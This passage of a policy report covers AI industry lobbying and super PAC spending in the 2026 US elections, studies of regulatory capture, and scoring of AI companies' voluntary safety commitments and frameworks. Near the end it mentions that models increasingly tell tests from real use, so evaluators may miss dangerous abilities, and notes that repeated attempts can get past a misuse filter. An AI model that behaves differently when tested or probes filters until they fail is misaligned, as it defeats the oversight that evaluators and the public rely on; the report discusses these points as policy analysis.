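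Counts of the same companies' spending can also differ. POGO put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 22% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. One possible reason is double counting, because a company's total normally includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, which report the same money as income. If a company spends $1 million, including $300,000 on an outside firm, adding both reports gives $1.3 million.

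Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The total includes payments from clients across the economy, many of which neither build AI models nor invest in them.

### How Public Citizen reaches $1.1 billion

The consumer group Public Citizen published a much larger figure while the White House was preparing its December 2025 order against state AI laws. Claypool (2025), in *Robo-Trump*, asked how the technology sector had become so powerful and answered that it had spent more than $1.1 billion on influence. The total has three parts:

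| Category | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Political spending | $764.5 million | Technology executives and investors, 2024 election cycle and 2025 |
| Lobbying | $314 million | All electronics and internet companies, first nine months of 2025 |
| Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom | $48.6 million | Gifts, pledges and one legal settlement |
| Total | $1,127.1 million | |

The total is added correctly, but it covers far more than AI policy. Musk accounts for $351 million, or 46% of the political spending. Most of his money went to electing Trump and other Republicans in 2024, the same year he supported SB 1047. About $103 million came from donors whom Claypool classifies as Democratic, such as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

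The lobbying figure includes spending by Samsung, eBay and a video game trade group. Google's $22 million for the ballroom settled Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube. The list of inauguration donors includes Hims & Hers Health, which sells medicines online.

Claypool counts $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has given half of that and promised the rest. The political spending falls from $764.5 million to about $165 million if we count only Andreessen, Horowitz, their firm, Huang and the $25 million that Brockman has given. Even that probably includes donations unrelated to AI, such as those made to support cryptocurrency.

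The $1.1 billion is therefore a fair estimate of what the technology sector and its richest people spent on federal politics in that period, but it is not a good measure of spending to stop AI regulation. A donor who gives for several reasons may still gain access that helps with all of them, but the filings cannot show how much of Musk's influence on AI policy came from his donations.

### Leading the Future

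The main super PAC network against state AI rules began in August 2025. Moore reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025) that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman had launched it with a claimed $100 million from the industry. Other backers included the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

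Leading the Future wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single set of light federal rules. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The network copied Fairshake, a group of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry set up for the 2024 elections, and hired Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, as one of its two leaders. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake raised a huge sum, punished candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties.

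Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. Such announcements can include pledges that donors later abandon. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million early in 2026, but they never did. According to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction". OpenAI had already said that no outside political group spoke for it, and some employees later said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

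Voters often could not tell that an advertisement came from the AI industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that by April, at least seven congressional candidates in Texas had received a combined $2.8 million of support from AI-linked super PACs. The groups ran advertisements that did not mention AI, and groups on both sides of the dispute had vague names. Such advertisements can still put a friendly legislator in office, but the result is not evidence of what voters think of AI.

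### The groups on the other side

Public First, the largest network in favour of stronger AI rules, began a few months after Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and a third that supports both. Public First Action says it had raised $80 million as of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026 and has since raised its total to $40 million, according to Gage. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's political side.

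Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not pay for election work. The gift could still free up other donors' money for that work. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on elections and half on research. If Anthropic's money pays for the research, the nonprofit can spend all $20 million on elections. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because Public First Action does not have to name all its donors. Like Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic has a commercial interest in which rules Congress chooses.

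Other groups oppose the industry's money for different reasons. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions, wants the industry's donations to embarrass any candidate who benefits from them. Tomorrow Together, led by two Democratic strategists, attacks candidates it considers too friendly to the industry. You Can Push Back has money from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who favours AI regulation.

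Meta funds its own political committees. As of June, Forge the Future was working on state races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow on state races in Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Two others, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant. Meta had spent only $1.9 million through the four committees by then, so it would rank among the largest participants in the 2026 elections by money raised but would be a very small one by money spent.

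### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they include different things.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| More than $190 million | Money that large technology companies put into super PACs for the midterms | Tech Oversight |
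| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Primary spending by the two largest AI networks | Sledge |

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, which leaves $80 million for AI. That nearly matches the $79 million in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), a figure taken from White's tracker. The smaller gap between $79 million and $72.3 million probably reflects which committees and payments each tracker includes.

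Money raised is harder to add up because committees transfer it to one another. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding the receipts of all three committees would count that $20 million twice.

Groups that favour AI regulation spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, about 59% more than the $27.9 million spent by Leading the Future's side. This contradicts the usual picture of industry money overwhelming its critics. The supporters of regulation did not necessarily have more money overall, because the count leaves out lobbying, state races, issue advertising by nonprofits and money that a network raised but had not spent. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

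### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the June 2026 primary would very probably decide the winner. The two main AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, or 42% of their primary spending.

Leading the Future had chosen him as an example. An early advertisement from its allies claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Stan puts the spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Together these come to about $23 million, slightly more than Sledge's total, so the exact split is uncertain. By either account, far more money went into this one House primary than OpenAI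 and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in the first half of the year.

Bores, whom Leading the Future had attacked, finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. The result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Nor does it show that the group's money beat Bores, whose supporters spent nearly twice as much. Without the attacks he might have won, or he might have done worse, since they brought him attention and donors. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

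### The November results

The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge calculated. Gage lists three competitive races that Leading the Future entered, all of which it lost:

- In South Carolina, Republican Darline Graham lost a Senate race to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".
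- In Montana, Republican Aaron Flint lost a House race after American Mission had spent about $590,000 on him.
- In North Carolina, Republican Laurie Buckhout lost a House race. American Mission had spent about $509,000 on her in the primary.

Sources disagree on the cost of the South Carolina race. Press reports put it at $4.8 million, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million, and the FEC records that Gage used show $3.2 million. Leading the Future did win in Florida, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat it backed, beat a Republican backed by Public First. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent money on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

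The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will represent San Francisco in Congress. The Republicans it backed mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Since the network backed candidates of both parties for the same reason, their different results suggest that party mattered more than AI money.

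On the other side, all six candidates whom Tomorrow Together targeted lost, as did all five whom Guardrails Alliance targeted. Gage reports this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Ohio senator Jon Husted, so there were ten candidates. The Democratic wave also explains most of this record, since nine of the ten were Republicans. It cannot easily explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who is a Democrat.

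### How safe bets inflate a success rate

After the election, Fairshake's spokesman said that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of about 92%. White separated the favourites from the close contests:

| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's candidate won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Both | 92 | 84 | 91% |

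White counts one fewer race and two fewer wins than Fairshake does, a trivial difference. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went on candidates who lost, because it put small sums into safe races and large sums into close ones.

A super PAC could get a similar record without influencing any voters. Suppose it backs 90 candidates who each have a 99% chance of winning and ten who each have a 40% chance. It should expect about 89 wins from the first group and four from the second, a success rate of 93%. If its advertisements raised the chance of every candidate in the second group from 40% to 50%, the success rate would rise only to 94%.

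Leading the Future used the same approach in the March primaries. American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Texas Republicans who each won more than half the vote and so avoided a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that these races "were never close". Even so, a new member of Congress may be grateful for $500,000 of unneeded advertising and may take the donor's call. A win rate doesn't measure that kind of influence, or whether the spending changed the election result.

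### What the results cannot show

The result of a race does not prove whether money affected the vote. Advertising that raises a candidate's share of the vote from 44% to 47% has worked unusually well, but the candidate still loses. Super PACs also choose many candidates because they are likely to win, so those candidates may have won without the spending.

Isolating the effect of AI money would require similar races that differed only in whether they received it, and the 2026 races do not meet that condition. Networks picked their targets deliberately, both sides spent on some candidates, and a national swing affected almost every contest. There were also too few close races to draw a conclusion. If a network backed three candidates who each had a 40% chance of winning, and its money had no effect, all three would lose about 22% of the time.

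Money can also influence legislators who never face an attack. Suppose a senator thinks that voting for an AI safety bill creates a 20% chance of a $10 million campaign against her, and that such a campaign would lower her chance of re-election by ten percentage points. On average, the threat lowers her chance by two points. If the support she gains from voters by backing the bill would raise it by only one point, she has a reason to oppose the bill. If she does, the super PAC has changed her vote without spending anything, and no filing will record its influence. One expensive race like Bores's could frighten many legislators.

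The threat's effect depends on whether legislators believe it. Fairshake claimed credit when Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, and the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase called opposing crypto "a good way to end your career". In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. If the senator in the example now thinks she would lose three points to a hostile campaign instead of ten, her expected loss from supporting the bill drops to 0.6 points, and supporting it becomes worthwhile.

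Politicians may fear AI money less than they did, for the same reason. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has money and has promised to continue, telling reporters that "2028 will show who actually cares". Some candidates may have started to worry that the industry's support will hurt them. Andrews made her opponent's ties to data centres part of the campaign, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

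### What the polls say

Polls have consistently found that Americans want more regulation of AI, contrary to the claims of executives who say deregulation is popular. The polls below were run by different organizations and asked different questions.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, March 2026 | Effects of data centres on the environment, energy costs and local life | About a third said more harm than good |
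| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% said too fast |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, autumn 2026 | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favour |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centres as a factor in voting | 56% said crucial or major |

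Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) want more regulation of AI. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but independent researchers got similar results. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes a University of Southern California survey that also found majority support, along with distrust of large technology companies in both parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll on a related question, in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

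Wording probably explains some of the variation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest support, for "independent safety standards". "Independent" and "safety" are both appealing words, and the phrase mentions no drawback. People might answer differently if told the standards would delay new medicines by six months. The plainer phrase "more regulation" got 20 points less support.

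The polls also differ on who should do the regulating. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), three-quarters of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry, which sounds more like Dean Ball's private regulators. Many people could sincerely give both answers, because they may like any regulator that sounds impartial and few have had a reason to compare the designs.

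These results also do not settle the argument over preemption. A person who wants more regulation could support the FRONTIER Act because it creates federal duties or oppose it because it blocks some state laws. The table includes no question in which people had to choose between new federal duties and those state laws.

Navigator Research found that people increasingly want Congress to deal with AI but rank it below inflation and the economy. This ranking matters because legislators respond most to people who will change their vote over an issue. Suppose 66% of voters want more AI regulation and 12% want less, but only 2% of the first group would choose a candidate based on the issue, compared with 20% of the second. Then 1.3% of the electorate would reward a legislator for regulating AI and 2.4% would punish her.

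The NBC exit poll is the best evidence that AI had become a voting issue by November, but it combined AI with data centres. A voter angry about her electricity bill could call the subject crucial without having any opinion on how OpenAI tests its models. The exit poll also did not establish which party gained. The AP-NORC poll found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI, according to the Associated Press report published in Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Together, the polls show that opposing all AI rules is unpopular, but not how many votes a particular safety law would win or lose.

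## Interview and text studies of industry influence

Lobbying reports and election results do not show whether companies changed what government did. Some researchers have looked for more direct evidence by analysing comments companies send to agencies and by interviewing people who work on AI policy.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argue that a rule an industry likes is not enough to show that the industry captured the regulator, though people have often treated it as a sign of capture since Stigler. Several generations of researchers had found that regulators' decisions partly matched an industry's wishes, but few had ruled out innocent explanations. The public may want the same thing as the industry, legislators may be representing constituents who work in it, or the regulator may have good reasons to treat some companies differently.

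Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wants anyone who alleges regulatory capture to identify how it happened. Wei, Ezell and colleagues adapted his work to define capture in AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Under their definition, a policy must go against the public interest, and industry must have caused it by influencing officials through a particular mechanism. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how hard this definition is to meet.

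| Case | Known channel | Did it change the outcome? | Was the outcome against the public interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump cancels the signing of the testing order | Sacks's phone call | Probably, by 12 days | Only if the order was worth having sooner |
| New York drops its ban on dangerous releases | Industry opposition; private contacts unknown | Quite likely | Only if the ban would have done more good than harm |
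| The Action Plan encourages open models | Public submissions | Unknown | Only if misuse outweighs the gains to researchers and startups |

Answering the last question requires deciding what the public interest is. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts agreed much less on goals such as innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. ProMarket has pointed out that capture has no accepted measure either. Moss and Carpenter add in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind, so a simple yes or no may be the wrong answer.

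### Submissions on the AI Action Plan

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied the 10,068 published comments on the AI Action Plan. They read 45 closely and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the full set. The model assigned each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate. It also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

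Researchers found that technology companies broadly agreed on American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about much else. Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary standards and documentation, while venture capital firms resisted even those. One, True Ventures, called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic was the main exception, because it wanted the government to require testing if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks.

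The close reading is more convincing than the classification. In a trial, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo assigned the same worldview about 85% of the time, but they could both be wrong in those cases. The instructions also required Gemini to label any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition a "national security hawk", so the size of that group partly reflects the instructions. The "civil society" group included trade associations, JPMorgan and PepsiCo, so it represents the public poorly.

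Carvão and colleagues published their paper in June 2025, a month before the Action Plan came out. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) later compared the submissions with the finished plan in *Whose Voice Counts?*, using topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of a text concerns each group. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and AI development. Individuals had written more about how AI would affect people's lives, and the plan reflected those concerns less.

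This is the kind of match Carpenter warns about, because Trump had called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI before anyone submitted a comment. A shared topic also doesn't mean a shared position, since a letter asking for export controls and a letter opposing them are about the same topic.

### The evidence companies supply

Companies might also gain influence by knowing more than the regulator. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases where well-resourced groups submit so much technical material that they gain control over an agency's decisions. If AI companies do this in public comments, their comments will probably contain more evidence than those from other commenters.

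In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction using comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. Every docket concerned AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. Removing short comments, duplicates and attachments left 2,664 comments. For one of their statistical models, they report only 26 dockets.

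A language model then extracted the citations. To check it, the researchers marked 4,813 passages in 101 documents by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of these passages, depending on their type, and about a fifth of what it returned did not match any marked passage. It was about equally accurate on links and footnotes, so these errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between groups. Another model identified sources that simple rules could not classify, and was right in 620 of the 623 cases the researchers checked.

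The table gives the number of citations their model predicts for a comment of typical length, calculated from the published ratios. The last column compares how often each group cited research articles with how often businesses did.

| Commenter | Expected citations | Research articles, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | About the same |
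| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times |

Businesses supplied less evidence than every other group except individuals. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do little to support the idea of information capture. They also think the result conflicts with companies' calls for evidence-based policy. But trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may rely on their associations to provide citations.

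About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but businesses were not unusual in this. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their figures show that only 15.6% of the research works businesses cited were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. Businesses did differ from other organisations in that 64% of their own research that they cited had not yet been peer reviewed.

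A citation count is an imperfect measure of how much information a comment contains. A company could fill ten pages with unpublished test results from its own models and cite nothing. The study would record no evidence in that comment, but officials might find it the most useful one they received. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

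Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them written by individuals. This is reasonable in a study of citations, but it leaves very little evidence about how agencies treat comments from ordinary people. The researchers also could not test whether any of the cited evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not produced one. They cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may acknowledge a comment mainly to protect itself in court.

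### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. They held 17 in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

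| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some questions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or supplying the computing power for it | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models or publicising only the good ones | 9 |
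| Status | Officials' deference to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Companies can set the agenda without being dishonest. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the numbers. Companies also told officials that regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. Several interviewees thought that voluntary safety frameworks also set the agenda, because legislators started from what companies were already doing. California legislators later did this with SB 53.

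Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the usual fear of Stigler's followers. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost billions of dollars. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

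These numbers count how many interviews mentioned each channel, but don't measure how well it works. Showing interviewees a list probably prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues did not invite anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models, so the interviews don't include those companies' own views.

The results also predate Sacks's entry into the White House and the creation of Leading the Future. One interviewee did mention that Andreessen Horowitz had announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views, and that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Donations would probably rank higher in interviews conducted today. A later study, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, also lists officials' shareholdings in the companies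 they regulate and retaliation against whistleblowers. Such lists help show where to look, but each item still has to pass Carpenter's test.

### Safety work as a defence against regulation

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety and privacy techniques to keep regulators away. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to escape an existing law and trying to change what the law will be.

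One cited example of escape from privacy law is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard compared encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought something in a shop. Google said the encryption kept each side from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Privacy laws often apply only to such information, so a company can argue that they do not cover the encrypted data. The encryption protected people from one kind of exposure, but Google still learned more about how its advertising affected them.

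Yew and Judge's best documented example of industry changing the law is open-source software. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave it out of the AI Act on the grounds that it was important to innovation, and the final law exempted much of it. This example has a request, a channel and a matching result. But universities and small developers also benefit from open models, so the industry and the public could easily have wanted the same thing.

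They also point out that companies describe their safety tests as rigorous when defending their own frameworks, and as immature when legislators want to act. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 said the young state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". These positions are compatible, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still change too quickly to write into a statute. Anthropic's later behaviour also fits poorly with the theory that it was using tests to ward off regulation. It said that the amended SB 1047 was probably worth its costs, and less than a year later it told the White House that testing should be compulsory in some cases.

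Their weakest argument is about alignment. They fear that if AI systems supervise other AI systems, legislators will see less need for human oversight, and courts will struggle to decide who is to blame when something goes wrong. Their main evidence is a claim in a European Parliament document that Anthropic's training method "ensures" its models follow a set of rules. The wording is careless, but they do not identify a law that it weakened.

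Yew and Judge acknowledge that the techniques may work as advertised. Their argument is therefore a reason to ask how else a safety measure benefits the company that adopts it, but it does not establish how often companies adopt such measures to avoid regulation.

### Why private access escapes these methods

The studies agree that companies exert much of their influence before anyone drafts a rule, by affecting which risks officials worry about and which solutions look practical. They also agree that the industry is divided, which makes it hard to say whose wishes a captured regulator would be following. None of them shows that companies have captured American AI policy.

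Text studies can analyse only written records. Tran and colleagues had to use a freedom of information request to get 146 comments that agencies had not published, but no docket would include Sacks's call to Trump. Interviews can uncover such unwritten exchanges, but they share the weaknesses of the anonymous accounts of that call.

Private access also makes the public record harder to interpret. A company that can call the president has little reason to spend weeks on a well-sourced comment. The thin comments that Tran and colleagues found could mean businesses have less influence than people assume, or that the most influential ones make their case elsewhere. Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

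Government documents are sometimes unavailable as well. Techdirt, quoting Axios, reported that the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to hear about its testing framework. The framework is unpublished, so researchers cannot compare it with what those companies asked for.

Registers of meetings would fill part of the gap by showing who met with officials, but researchers would still need notes or witnesses to learn what those people asked for and whether it changed anyone's mind. The European Commission keeps such a register, which allowed one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed to report that 77% of the registered AI meetings held by its senior members in 2023 were with industry. Most of the interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb the industry's influence.

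## Scoring companies against their safety promises

Private lobbying leaves few records, but AI companies have made many of their safety promises in public, where outsiders can check them. Three groups of researchers have scored companies on those promises, using evidence from 2023 to June 2026. The case for self-governance is much stronger if companies reliably keep their promises without a law requiring it.

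### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to:

- have staff and outside experts try to make new models misbehave (red-teaming), for example by helping with weapons or hacking;
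- share information about dangerous abilities with governments and one another;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which a thief could use to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them;
- publish reports on new models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
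- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

At first, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company slightly behind the leader could release its best model yet without doing any of the promised tests. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own previous best. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not cancel them.

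Sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few others joined later. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how it will stay below them. The UK government announced that in the most extreme cases companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

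The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve that had done so. Six others had promised a framework but had not published one, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai.

### How a safety framework works

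A framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model can do something dangerous, the company will add certain safeguards, and if it can't add them, it will stop. METR (2025) found several usual parts, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, security for the model's weights, safeguards against misuse, and conditions for halting a release. In practice a company goes through these steps:

1. **Describe the harm.** One of Meta's scenarios is an AI that carries out an entire break-in to a well-protected corporate network.
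2. **Set a capability threshold.** For that scenario, Meta gives the example of a model that reliably solves complex hacking challenges as well as a professional. One of OpenAI's thresholds is AI that makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.
3. **Test the model.** Evaluators have to give it the tools and extra training that a determined attacker would use, or they will underestimate it.
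4. **Add safeguards.** Some protect the weights from theft. Others stop customers from misusing the model, for example by filtering its answers or limiting who can use it.
5. **Stop if the safeguards are not good enough.** OpenAI commits to halting development of a model at its highest thresholds. xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down.
6. **Decide who makes the call.** At OpenAI an internal safety group advises, the company's leaders can overrule it, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

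Companies test their models only occasionally, so a model can become dangerous between tests. Suppose a model is dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and scores can rise by 15 points between tests. The company should add its safeguards at 45%, since a model that scores 50% today may pass 60% before the next test. Anthropic's 2025 framework specified how often it would test, in terms of both months and computing power. Seven of the twelve companies said almost nothing about how often they would test.

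No company has set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks they must stop. Even a high share might not be enough. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The company also needs to notice the failed attempts and close the account.

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards in response to competition. In its 2025 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from doing so would be small. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The frameworks then permit the same race described earlier between companies A and B, which they were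 supposed to prevent.

Every step after the third depends on the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability before release. The company would then add no safeguards, even though it had followed its framework perfectly.

### Did companies keep the White House promises?

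Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. They scored all 16 signatories using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

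The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic met 24 and Google 23. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met four.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. That average is uncertain because the paper's detailed results put it at 23%. The data company Palantir gets all three indicators on weights in those results, but the summary lists it among the zeros. Even at the higher average, companies had published very little evidence of security.

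The companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%. But half of them passed automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through testing agreements with the office that is now CAISI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Supporters of self-governance could argue that an industry body makes its members more careful, but the gap could equally mean that the largest developers have more staff to write reports, or that careful companies were more likely to join. Wang and colleagues measured each company once, so, unlike King and Lenox in their study of chemical plants, they could not test whether members improved after joining.

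These findings cover 2024. The companies have since replaced their models and rewritten many of their policies, so the 83% score does not describe OpenAI today.

### How strong are the frameworks?

A weak promise is easy to keep, so Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the promises rather than the companies' compliance with them. They rated the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

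Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately high, based on methods that airlines and reactor operators have had decades to develop.

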